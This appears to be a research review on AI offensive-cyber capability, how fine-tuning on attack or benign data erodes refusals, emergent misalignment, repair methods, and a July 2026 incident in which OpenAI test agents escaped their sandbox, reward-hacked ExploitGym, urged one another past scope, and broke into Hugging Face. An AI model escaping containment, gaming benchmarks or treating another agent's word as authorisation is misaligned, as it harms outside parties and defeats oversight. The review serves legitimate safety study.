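AISI considers cyber skill largely a by-product of better coding and greater autonomy. To carry out an attack, an agent has to read unfamiliar code, run tools, interpret errors, guess how a system behaves, test that guess, and keep track of all this for hours. A programmer debugging a large system does the same things, so a model that gets better at them for programming also gets better at attacking, even if no one has taught it to attack.

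Results from the ranges fit this well. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, though the AI Security Institute later reported 3 for GPT-5.5. The institute's Zero Energy results, in which Astra succeeded and Sol did not, also fit. None of these three models is specialised for cyber work.

The August results include a smaller piece of evidence. On the report-writing test, Sol also beat GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous generation's specialised model, which OpenAI had last updated only weeks before Sol's release in July. On that test, general progress very quickly overtook the lead from specialised training, though such a lead may still be worth having.

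The best evidence on the other side comes from the Cyber-Zero experiments. Zhuo and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained for software engineering, and it solved 12.7% of the hacking tasks. An ordinary model of the same size and family solved 23.2%, so the software engineering training had apparently made the first model worse at attacks. The team concluded that debugging skills do not transfer to security, which requires more exploration and familiarity with specialised tools.

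I think that conclusion is too strong. The smaller software model scored zero because it failed to follow instructions, and the larger one may have had a milder form of the same problem. The result shows that narrow training can damage a small model's general abilities, but the by-product argument is about broad improvement in very large models.

A more serious problem for the argument is that a model sold as "general-purpose" may still have been trained on security tasks, and developers rarely publish what their training included. Capture-the-flag tasks are convenient for reinforcement learning, and a developer could easily include thousands of them when training an ordinary coding model. If OpenAI did this with Astra, some of the security skill that looks like a by-product of general training was taught directly. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's jump to 76% raises the same doubt, since a coding model's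 training might well include security exercises.

So attack skill will probably keep rising in models nobody markets for attacks, as the by-product view implies. The published results can't establish whether it would also rise in models that had seen no offensive material.

### The comparison that is missing

Few studies compare specialised and general training using equal computing power. Such a study would train copies of one base model, using the same amount of computing power for each. One copy would train on offensive security material, another on ordinary programming and a third on a broad mixture. All of them would then attempt the same new tasks, in the same harness and with the same budget. A further copy, trained only to refuse less, would show how much of the apparent gain comes from greater willingness to attempt the tasks.

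Published work only partly shows how training on offensive material affects capability. The Cyber-Zero paper compares security training with software training, but the software models came from another team and were trained on different data, in a different amount. OpenAI compares each Cyber model with its base model, but the Cyber model has had extra training and, at least in August, used more tokens in the tests. Nie and colleagues reviewed security agents and found that assessment methods often cannot be compared between papers, so it is risky to combine separate studies to get an answer.

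A university could afford to experiment on small open-weight models, but the result may depend on the model's size. A few hundred worked examples can make a visible difference to a small model, which still lacks much of the basic material, whereas Astra's training may already cover nearly everything in them. An experiment at Astra's scale would need a developer's cooperation.

As a less ambitious test, AISI could run GPT-6 Cyber on Zero Energy. Comparing success rates would reveal little, because Astra's is already perfect. But Astra's successes cost a median of $429 each. If GPT-6 Cyber succeeded for a fraction of that, or got as far as Astra while starting from a genuinely external position, the specialised training would have produced an improvement that the current ratings don't measure.

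## What training on offensive material does to refusals and other safety behaviour

Open-weight models can become much less safe after training on attack material, but the material may not be the main cause, because training on harmless data can also weaken refusals. Two University of Kent studies trained models on attack material but didn't check how much less safe harmless data would have made them. The safety losses in those studies were side effects, whereas OpenAI reduced GPT-5.6-Cyber's refusals on purpose.

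### The CyberLLMInstruct study

*CyberLLMInstruct* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) presents a dataset of 54,928 pairs of security instructions and responses. Malware accounts for 35% of the pairs, and phishing and similar deception for another 25%. The rest cover subjects such as attacks on passwords and internet-connected devices. The material came from official standards, research papers, vulnerability records, capture-the-flag tasks and samples of real malicious content. The malicious examples contain outlines of programs instead of working code.

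The researchers tested seven open-weight models before and after fine-tuning them. The models ranged from Phi 3 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, to a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion. The safety tests followed a list of ten major risks in language model applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The testing tool DeepEval produced hostile inputs for 25 weaknesses and varied each one in 11 ways, for 275 attacks in total. A language model then scored the responses from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure).

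Scores fell for every model in every category. The table shows three of the models before and after training.

| Risk | Phi 3 Mini 3.8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0.88 → 0.40 | 0.95 → 0.15 | 0.85 → 0.20 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 0.89 → 0.45 | 0.90 → 0.25 | 0.82 → 0.42 |
| Data and model poisoning | 0.85 → 0.40 | 0.93 → 0.20 | 0.90 → 0.22 |
| Improper output handling | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.94 → 0.35 | 0.87 → 0.38 |
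| Excessive agency | 0.86 → 0.38 | 0.92 → 0.25 | 0.89 → 0.28 |

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input to make it follow someone else's instructions. This is a practical danger for a penetration-testing agent because it has to read its target's web pages and files. An instruction hidden in one of them could lead the agent to act outside the scope of the test.

Some of the category names are misleading. The "data and model poisoning" tests checked for biased, toxic, illegal, graphic or physically dangerous content, so this score is the closest to an ordinary measure of refusals. It is also the most worrying result, because much of that content has nothing to do with computers.

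The training also raised the models' scores on CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test of security knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B did best on the shortest version, going from 81.25% to 92.50%. That version has only 80 questions, so the gain is nine more correct answers. On the full set of 10,000 questions, the model went from 71.25% to 88.50%, which is stronger evidence of improvement.

Some of the gains do not reflect new knowledge. Phi 3 Mini started at 5% on the short version, far below chance, so it was probably giving answers that the scoring software could not read. Part of its rise to 53.75% must come from learning to answer in the right format. It reached only 19.18% on the full set.

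### A second study by the same group

In *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, the same group (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) then repeated the safety tests with garak, an NVIDIA tool that runs fixed sets of attacks. They used the same dataset and four models, three of them from the first study. The fourth was DeepSeek R1 8B, which reasons before it answers. The 14,395 tests covered seven of the ten OWASP risks.

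The researchers also tried to fix the problem by having a larger DeepSeek model reword every training pair. The new versions kept the technical content but added warnings about misuse, a statement of the legal limits and an explanation of how defenders use the information. The researchers chose that model partly because several others refused to process the material.

The results are failure rates, so higher numbers are worse.

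| Model and risk | Original | After training | After training on reworded pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, prompt injection | 9.1% | 68.7% | 6.3% |
| Mistral 7B, data and model poisoning | 12.4% | 71.8% | 11.9% |
| Mistral 7B, misinformation | 16.0% | 74.6% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B, prompt injection | 9.5% | 72.0% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B, data and model poisoning | 14.0% | 75.0% | 11.0% |
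| DeepSeek R1 8B, misinformation | 17.6% | 77.5% | 19.0% |

After training on the reworded pairs, all four models failed less often than the original models in six of the seven categories. In the seventh, misinformation, all four still failed more often. ElZemity and colleagues conclude that rewording preserves technical usefulness, but their results cover only safety and running time. Repeating the CyberMetric test would show how much security knowledge the models gained from the reworded pairs.

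The paper has the same researchers, dataset and most of the same models as the first study, so it isn't an independent replication, although the researchers describe it as an independent validation. It does show that the loss of safety doesn't depend on one testing tool. Another team would have to repeat the work with its own attack material to rule out a problem with the data or the training settings.

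### Harmless data can weaken refusals too

Training on harmless data can make a model less safe. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model on ordinary public datasets, then gave them 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions and answers, 31.8% of its responses received the highest harm rating. Malware was one of four categories in which safety was consistently weakest after training on harmless data, so a model can become more willing to help with malware without seeing any in its new training data.

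Newer models have the same problem. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B, which was also in the CyberLLMInstruct study, complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning, while its weakened versions complied with between 34% and 84%.

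The type of data mattered a lot. Three of the datasets consisted of varied instructions with helpful answers, and they weakened refusals in 54 of the 63 versions in the main experiment. The other two contained maths problems and medical exam questions. These usually left refusals intact, although the maths problems raised one model's compliance by 23 to 35 points. CyberLLMInstruct also consists of instructions and answers, so it would probably weaken refusals even if its subject were unrelated to security.

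Cao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to tell from the original model's internal activity whether a request was harmful. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to the 138 fine-tuned versions. It separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version when applied at the end of the request. When applied at the last point before the answer began, it missed a median of 39% of the harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals.

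So the models retained the distinction between harmful and harmless requests but had become less likely to act on it. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a different method and similarly concluded that harmless training makes a model more compliant in general but leaves it able to recognise harmful requests. This is fairly good news for repairing models, since restoring refusals should be easier than teaching the distinction again. However, a probe only shows that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

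Further training alone does not seem to be enough to cause the damage. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a small Llama model on identical questions. Some copies learned from the datasets' own answers, and others from answers the model itself had written. The self-written answers did far less damage, so the researchers infer that the new content or format of the datasets' answers is mostly responsible.

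### The control that would settle it

To isolate the effect of the offensive content, a researcher would also train a copy of the model on an equal amount of neutral material, with the same settings and the same style of answer. If *C* is the attack success rate, then

total change = *C*(offensive) − *C*(original), and

change due to the offensive content = *C*(offensive) − *C*(neutral).

Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests, a copy trained on neutral material complies with 45%, and a copy trained on offensive material complies with 65%. The second copy's compliance is 60 points higher than the original's, but only 20 of those points come from the offensive content. Without the neutral copy for comparison, all 60 would appear to come from the offensive content.

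Neither study by ElZemity and colleagues had such a copy. Both compared each trained model only with its original, so the results show that this training made the models less safe, but not that the attack material was the cause.

The reworded pairs in the second study are the closest thing to a control. They covered the same attacks, yet most of the damage disappeared, which suggests that how an answer treats a request matters more than the subject. But the rewording also taught the models to give warnings, which is a form of safety training, so the reworded pairs can't replace neutral data.

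A third copy, trained only on defensive security material, would show whether a model becomes less cautious because it has learned about attacks or just because it has been trained to answer questions about security.

### Do ordinary users cause this by accident?

Researchers disagree about how often this happens to people who fine-tune a model for a specific task. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues concluded in *Do as I do (Safely)* (2024) that well-meaning users were unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues argued the opposite in *DataRx* (August 2026).

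DataRx trained three models on seven tasks, including maths, translation and programming. Each was trained at two learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the model's parameters. The higher rate damaged safety much more in all three models on most tasks, but it also usually gave better results on the task. A user who cares only about the task therefore has good reason to choose the higher rate.

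How safe a model was to begin with also mattered. Before any fine-tuning, one of the three, an older Mistral model, complied with 65.5% of the requests in one test, compared with 12.75% for Llama 3 8B and 9.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The Mistral model became substantially less safe even at the lower learning rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier work looked more reassuring because it used safer models and gentler settings.

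The results could support either view, depending on how high an attack success rate must be for a model to count as harmful. At the higher learning rate, the average attack success rate over the seven tasks was 20.24% for Llama 3 and 19.06% for Qwen. The original models' averages on the same three tests, calculated from figures in the team's DataShield paper, were about 7% and 9%. The rate more than doubled for both models, but they still refused about four-fifths of the harmful requests.

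Other results show how much the task and the training set-up matter. Cao and colleagues used the same learning rate as DataRx's higher setting, but with shorter training runs, and found that training on maths problems left most models' refusals intact. By contrast, *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack success rate of 66.0% after training a version of Llama 2 on maths, and only 6.2% after training it to classify film reviews. The researchers had safety-trained the model themselves, so it may have been more fragile than a commercial one. Philip Torr and Adel Bibi worked on both this paper and the reassuring 2024 one.

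Training settings may account for part of the damage in the cyber studies too. For CyberLLMInstruct, ElZemity and colleagues used the higher of DataRx's learning rates and went through the data ten times, while DataRx went through it once. If a security firm used a lower learning rate or fewer passes, its model might lose less of its safety behaviour, but it might also learn less.

### How much the scores vary

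Two training runs with the same data and settings can produce models with different safety scores. Each run uses a random seed, a number that determines chance elements such as the order of the examples. In the study by Fraser and colleagues, a Llama model trained on one harmless dataset fulfilled 73% or 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. They also got different scores when they ran the same safety test five times on a single model, because the model's answers are partly random.

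Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset with three seeds. Within a combination, the highest and lowest compliance rates differed by a median of 5 points and a maximum of 26. In 4 of 40 combinations, one run would have counted as weakened and another as unharmed. A developer who retrained a model with a new seed therefore couldn't rely on tests of the earlier version.

Random variation is unlikely to explain the losses in the cyber studies, which were much larger. Llama 3.1 8B's score for prompt injection fell by 0.80 on a scale of 0 to 1, and every model got worse. But a difference of 10 or 20 points between two models could disappear in another run, which casts doubt on finer comparisons, such as the finding that Phi 3 Mini lost less safety than the larger models.

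### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Some narrow training does more than weaken a model's refusals. In emergent misalignment, a model learns one kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly in unrelated situations. Fraser and colleagues place emergent misalignment between deliberately harmful training and harmless training.

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues gave the first demonstration by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for ordinary programming help and received code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as giving dangerous advice or arguing that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

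This experiment had the kind of controls that the cyber studies lack. Copies of GPT-4o did not become misaligned when trained on secure code, or when trained on insecure code that users had openly requested for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, which seems to have depended on the answers secretly harming the user.

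This result is mildly reassuring for penetration testing, because a tester asks for an attack openly and has permission to carry it out. It also fits the results from the reworded pairs. Developers may therefore benefit from keeping the authorisation and purpose of each test in the training records instead of reducing them to a list of successful attacks. Nobody seems to have tested this directly on penetration-testing records.

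Turner, Soligo and colleagues have since reproduced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. Up to 40% of their models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. A team at OpenAI also reproduced it, and found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

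A standard test of refusals could miss harmful behaviour caused by training on insecure code. The model that Betley and colleagues trained on such code still refused most harmful requests, but it also expressed harmful views that nobody had asked for. A developer who trains a model on flawed or malicious code would need to test for unprompted harmful views as well as refusals.

### Repairs and what they cost

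Most repairs try to improve a model at its new task while keeping it safe. The general objective is

total loss = task loss + *λ* × safety loss.

A loss is a measure of error that training tries to reduce. The task loss is high when the model gives little probability to the right answers on the new task. The safety loss measures the same kind of error on safety examples, where many of the desired answers are refusals. The weight *λ* sets how much the safety loss counts.

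With *λ* = 0, the formula describes ordinary fine-tuning, and nothing protects the refusals. Suppose a change to the model would reduce the task loss by 0.30 and increase the safety loss by 0.20. The total loss falls by 0.10 when *λ* = 1, so training favours the change, but it rises by 0.10 when *λ* = 2, so training discourages it. A high weight therefore protects safety by giving up some improvements at the task.

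*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on how much safety and capability a model can lose. Part of the safety limit shrinks in proportion to 1/*λ*, where *λ* is the weight on the safety examples. The rest depends on how closely those examples resemble the ones from the model's original safety training, so a higher weight can't make up for poor examples. The capability limit grows with *λ* and with how much the two datasets disagree about how to answer the same requests.

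That second result suggests that this kind of repair is unusually difficult in security. Security task data may show a model helping with the same attack that the safety examples show it refusing, whereas maths problems and safety examples rarely contain the same requests. This is still a prediction, because Chen and colleagues did not test security data and used general instructions as a stand-in for safety examples.

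Mixing safety examples into the training data is the most direct way to limit the loss of safety behaviour. Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to the Alpaca data used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the share of responses with the highest harm rating fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 safety examples the share was 22.1%, so the extra examples did not help.

The choice of safety examples can matter more than the number. DataRx picks those that would teach a model the most, by comparing the refusal in each example with the model's own response to the same request. With no safety examples, Llama 3's average attack success rate was 20.24%. Adding randomly chosen examples from a dataset called BeaverTails raised it to 59.23%, while adding DataRx's selection from BeaverTails lowered it to 13.70%. The paper's headline result is the difference between those last two figures, but the improvement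 over using no safety examples was only about 6.5 points. Random examples from a better dataset, Aegis, brought the rate down to 7.50%, and DataRx's selection from Aegis brought it to 4.31%. A developer would therefore gain more from finding a good safety dataset than from selecting examples within a poor one.

**Limiting parameter change** holds the model close to its original state. One method, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how important each parameter is for safe behaviour and penalises changes to the important ones. In the formula, the safety loss becomes

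½ × the sum of *F*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ*)² over all parameters,

where *θ*ᵢ is the new value of a parameter, *θ*ᵢ* is its value in the safe model and *F*ᵢ is its estimated importance. Another method, learning without forgetting, lets the parameters move but penalises changes in the model's internal responses to the new task data.

Alssum and colleagues compared these methods with dark experience replay, which mixes in stored safety examples along with a record of how the safe model responded to them. They trained copies of Llama 2 on harmless maths and coding data.

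| Method | Attack success after maths training | Maths score | Attack success after coding training | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

Replay almost eliminated harmful compliance and lowered the score on each task by two or three points. Elastic weight consolidation did badly on both safety and task performance. After maths training, the model still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests, and after coding training it scored less than half of what it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

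Replay can also make a model refuse more harmless requests, which the table does not show. In a harder experiment, in which a tenth of the training data was harmful, Alssum and colleagues gave the models harmless requests that looked suspicious. After maths training with replay, the model refused 14.4% of them, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Learning without forgetting kept this figure to 3.0%, but it stopped protecting the model when the harmful share of the data rose to a fifth. Unnecessary refusals would be a serious nuisance in penetration testing, where nearly every legitimate request looks suspicious.

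**Filtering the training data** removes the examples most likely to make a model more compliant. DataShield estimates this effect for each example from the model's internal activity before training starts. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the full Alpaca dataset raised its attack success rate on one test from 11.00% to 61.75%. With the riskiest 20% of examples removed, the rate rose to only 32.50%, so filtering prevented a little over half of the increase. On a second dataset, filtering reduced the rate after training from 80.50% to 47.00%.

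Filtering may work less well for attack material. The examples that most increase a model's compliance could be the detailed answers about attacks that a security firm wants it to learn from. Dropping a fifth of the data might then remove much of the benefit along with the harm.

The experiments on replay, filtering and limits on parameter change used general instructions or harmless tasks such as maths and coding. Rewording the training pairs is the only one of these repairs that its developers tried on attack material. A useful next experiment would apply replay to CyberLLMInstruct and measure harmful compliance, unnecessary refusals and performance on practical security tasks.

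### Client data in training records

Penetration test records can contain passwords, maps of a client's network and details of unfixed vulnerabilities. Language models sometimes reproduce parts of their training text word for word, so a model trained on such records might reveal one client's secrets to another.

The cyber studies do not measure this risk. In the first study by ElZemity and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B's score for sensitive information disclosure fell from 0.90 to 0.25, but the training material came from standards, reports and malware samples, not from clients. The drop suggests that a trained model is easier to trick into revealing confidential information in general, but it doesn't show that the model had memorised any.

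A firm could measure the risk by planting unique fake passwords in its records before training and checking afterwards whether the model produces them. It could also replace real passwords, names and addresses with invented ones. This should reduce performance only slightly, because the model needs to learn how the tester found a password and where it worked, not the password itself.

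## The July 2026 containment failure at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their sandbox and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. In several of the trials and experiments above, agents went out of scope on practice networks. This incident happened during routine testing at a leading developer, and the target was a real company.

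The agents were attempting ExploitGym, the benchmark on turning vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the sandbox was the main protection for everyone outside it. The agents escaped the sandbox and then broke into Hugging Face, using software flaws and login credentials that other people had left exposed online.

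According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the failure. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that contacted one another when they should have been isolated, about 700 of which joined the attack. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at 7 to 13 July. They left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and they did not assess OpenAI's safeguards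 or repairs. OpenAI could redact non-public information.

An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and Greenblatt (2026) puts its share at roughly 5%.

### From the first alert to the discovery

OpenAI took 23 days from its first security alert to work out that its agents had attacked another company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings.

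| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent reach the internet and contact other agents without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and open a security incident |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
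| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the intrusion to its own models and informs Hugging Face |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. The monitoring tool worked, and staff traced the activity to the right evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Perhaps the activity seemed less alarming once they knew it came from the company's own test. When suspicious traffic is traced to a security test, someone still has to check whether the agent is within scope, and have the authority to stop it if it isn't.

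The restart on 7 July is more a matter of responsibility than of monitoring, because OpenAI's staff already knew that agents had taken control of an internal service. They had taken the service offline, removed the credentials the agents had used and blocked the flaw. Those steps would have been reasonable after an ordinary break-in, but the leaders handling the incident didn't understand the significance of the contact between agents, which another team had noticed in late May. They closed one escape route and put similar agents back to work on the same kind of task. Agents were on the internet again by the early hours of 8 July.

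OpenAI admits that this kind of behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incident. The researchers who understood the models and the security staff who ran the response each had part of the information. A penetration testing firm could easily have the same problem if separate teams manage the agent and the network.

OpenAI noticed nothing during the three-day break-in, and the next alert came six days after it ended. That alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face's. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations.

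OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That seems plausible, since the agents often described their plans openly. But OpenAI had improved the monitors to detect these particular behaviours after studying the incident, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well they would handle a new kind of misbehaviour. The alert in June also shows that an early warning is useless if the run continues.

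Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew it was involved. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI realised its agents were responsible on 20 July, when staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI evidently had no quick way to check which outside systems its agents had attacked, something a professional tester should be able to do from the engagement log.

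Responders did not begin to stop the ExploitGym runs until 17:37 UTC on 19 July, about five and a half hours after the final alert at 12:03. In between, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that all work with the family of models responsible was shut down, but on 29 July it found another copy still running.

### Why the agents kept going

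OpenAI's explanation begins with reward hacking. ExploitGym is supposed to measure whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, but the agents looked for easier ways to pass. In an early report, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models were looking for solutions in Hugging Face's datasets, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' reasoning that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how ExploitGym scored answers. Many of the agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating, but they believed the scoring software would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the agents gained nothing from breaking into Hugging Face. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed their main reason for the attack.

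The second cause is persistence. The agents rarely gave up on a task, and OpenAI had let some of them reason far more than its customers can. The more an agent reasoned, the more likely it was to join in the unauthorised activity. But customers want persistence, because most real vulnerabilities take many failed attempts to find. A developer therefore can't just remove it in training, and has to teach the model when to stop.

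The third cause is that many of the tasks had no known solution. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. If the agents had discussed tasks at random, about 22% of those they discussed would have come from this group. In fact 93% did. Per task, the difference is even larger:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

So the agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a task that no model had solved as one that at least one model had. Since there were only 198 unsolved tasks, they can have discussed at most about 15 of the other 700.

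These figures are strong evidence of a link between hopeless tasks and misconduct, but they don't isolate the cause. An agent with a solvable task often finishes and stops, while one with an impossible task keeps working and has more time to misbehave. The benchmark's creators have acknowledged that some tasks may be impossible, but others in the group may just be very hard. OpenAI could separate the effect of impossibility from that of extra time by giving agents the same amount of time on solvable and impossible tasks. It could also test whether agents behave better when they are allowed to report that a task can't be done.

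That last option matters a great deal in penetration testing, where the correct result on a well-defended network may be a report that the tester found no way in. Practice targets nearly always have a known weakness, so a model trained on them may treat every secure system as one it hasn't broken into yet.

OpenAI also found that the agents influenced one another. One paused because the task did not permit an attack on an outside company. Another told it to go ahead, and it continued, describing this message as authorisation. The agent in the trial by Yu and colleagues similarly mistook a tester's choice of next step for authorisation. Other agents at OpenAI recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join in, so the models could evidently tell where the limits were, but many went past them anyway.

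### What the production harness changed

After the incident, OpenAI built the test mentioned earlier. In that test, its production harness and instructions could cut models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, compared with the brief, generic instructions it uses for research models. This suggests that customers face a much lower risk than the incident implies.

The result is less precise than it sounds. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and has not published either of the rates it compared. Its technical report attributes the drop in one place to the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in another to ChatGPT's harness. OpenAI also writes that the tendency "can drop" this far, which may describe the best case.

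A hundredfold reduction may also leave too much risk when a developer runs many agents. If half of all agents attacked forbidden systems under the research set-up, 0.5% would still do so after the reduction, or 50 in every 10,000. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments, and once one had found a way out, others could use it.

OpenAI also replayed some of the agents' work to a second model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary tests, this model flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI uses it in products but had not applied it to the evaluations. Developers will still need to switch off some safeguards to measure what a model can do, but blocking attacks on outsiders needn't interfere, because the block only has to distinguish the authorised target from everything else.

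### Whether offensive training was to blame

During training, the main model had become more inclined to break rules. OpenAI searched its records of the model's reasoning and found that the model increasingly cheated and probed systems outside its tasks. The overall rate of unauthorised contact between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

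Training sometimes rewarded this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it into its answer and received a good score. Each such success made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but it trains models on so many tasks that some faulty ones always remain.

None of the reports show that offensive security material caused the increase, and OpenAI has not published how much of that material it trained the model on. The clearest examples of rule-breaking during training also come from ordinary tasks. In May, an agent tried to get around its network restrictions because it couldn't open files it needed to fill in a spreadsheet. A few days later, another agent was missing a file from a protein database and tried to get it from other agents. Broken tasks and a reward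 for finishing them may be enough to explain the tendency to break rules.

Settling the question would require a controlled comparison of the kind missing from the studies of cyber training. Someone would have to train another copy of the model on the same tasks with the broken ones removed, which would be extremely expensive at the scale of OpenAI's research models.

Even if offensive material didn't make the agents more willing to break rules, their skill at attacking made their rule-breaking much more harmful. The agent with the spreadsheet tried to reach the internet on 8 May and failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded. An equally persistent model with less security skill might have failed thousands of times and never left its sandbox. So training that improves attack skill can make misconduct more harmful without making it more common. The same is true of general progress in coding,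 if attack skill is largely a by-product of it.

### Stronger isolation

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could reach shared services inside the company that did. Compromising one of those services was enough to open a path to the outside. OpenAI now runs high-risk work in separate virtual machines and restricts network access around each sandbox and around the whole cluster. It bars this work from reaching the internet even indirectly, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services.

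The two network restrictions help only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that agents can find. If the flaws are unrelated, agents will get through both 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If both restrictions rely on the same service, a single flaw may defeat both, raising the risk back to 10%. The real probabilities are unknown, and they rise as agents improve or make more attempts. OpenAI therefore also plans to have its own models attack the sandboxes regularly, to find such flaws before a test agent does.

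Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A stronger agent will find flaws in stronger sandboxes, so developers also need agents that don't try to escape. A security firm also can't isolate its agent as completely as OpenAI can, because the agent needs network access to the client's systems to do its job.

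### Monitoring and the conditions for a restart

OpenAI now requires its reasoning monitors to run on all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Severe alerts go to staff at any hour. If the responders can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a system to stop evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

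This rule would probably have changed what happened in June. The alert on 27 June was accurate, so under the new rule, the staff's correct explanation of where the activity came from would not have been enough to keep the run going. But the rule still depends on tired people making quick decisions about complicated behaviour, and on managers accepting unnecessary pauses.

Restarting work is also harder than it was on 7 July. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July and did not let its less risky cyber evaluations resume automatically. It now decides on each piece of work separately, with conditions on network, instructions, monitoring and review. It has also promised clearer rules about who may stop a run and who may approve a restart.

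The company also paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August, after new security requirements were in place. Some smaller experiments were still on hold at the start of September. These delays were a substantial setback for a company in a competitive market, and they make its promises more credible. But most of the public evidence about the delays and the repairs comes from OpenAI, because the outside investigators did not cover either.

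OpenAI's failure was unusual in its scale, but other companies' models have behaved similarly. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has had cases in which agents escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones.

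### Whether GPT-6 Astra stays in scope

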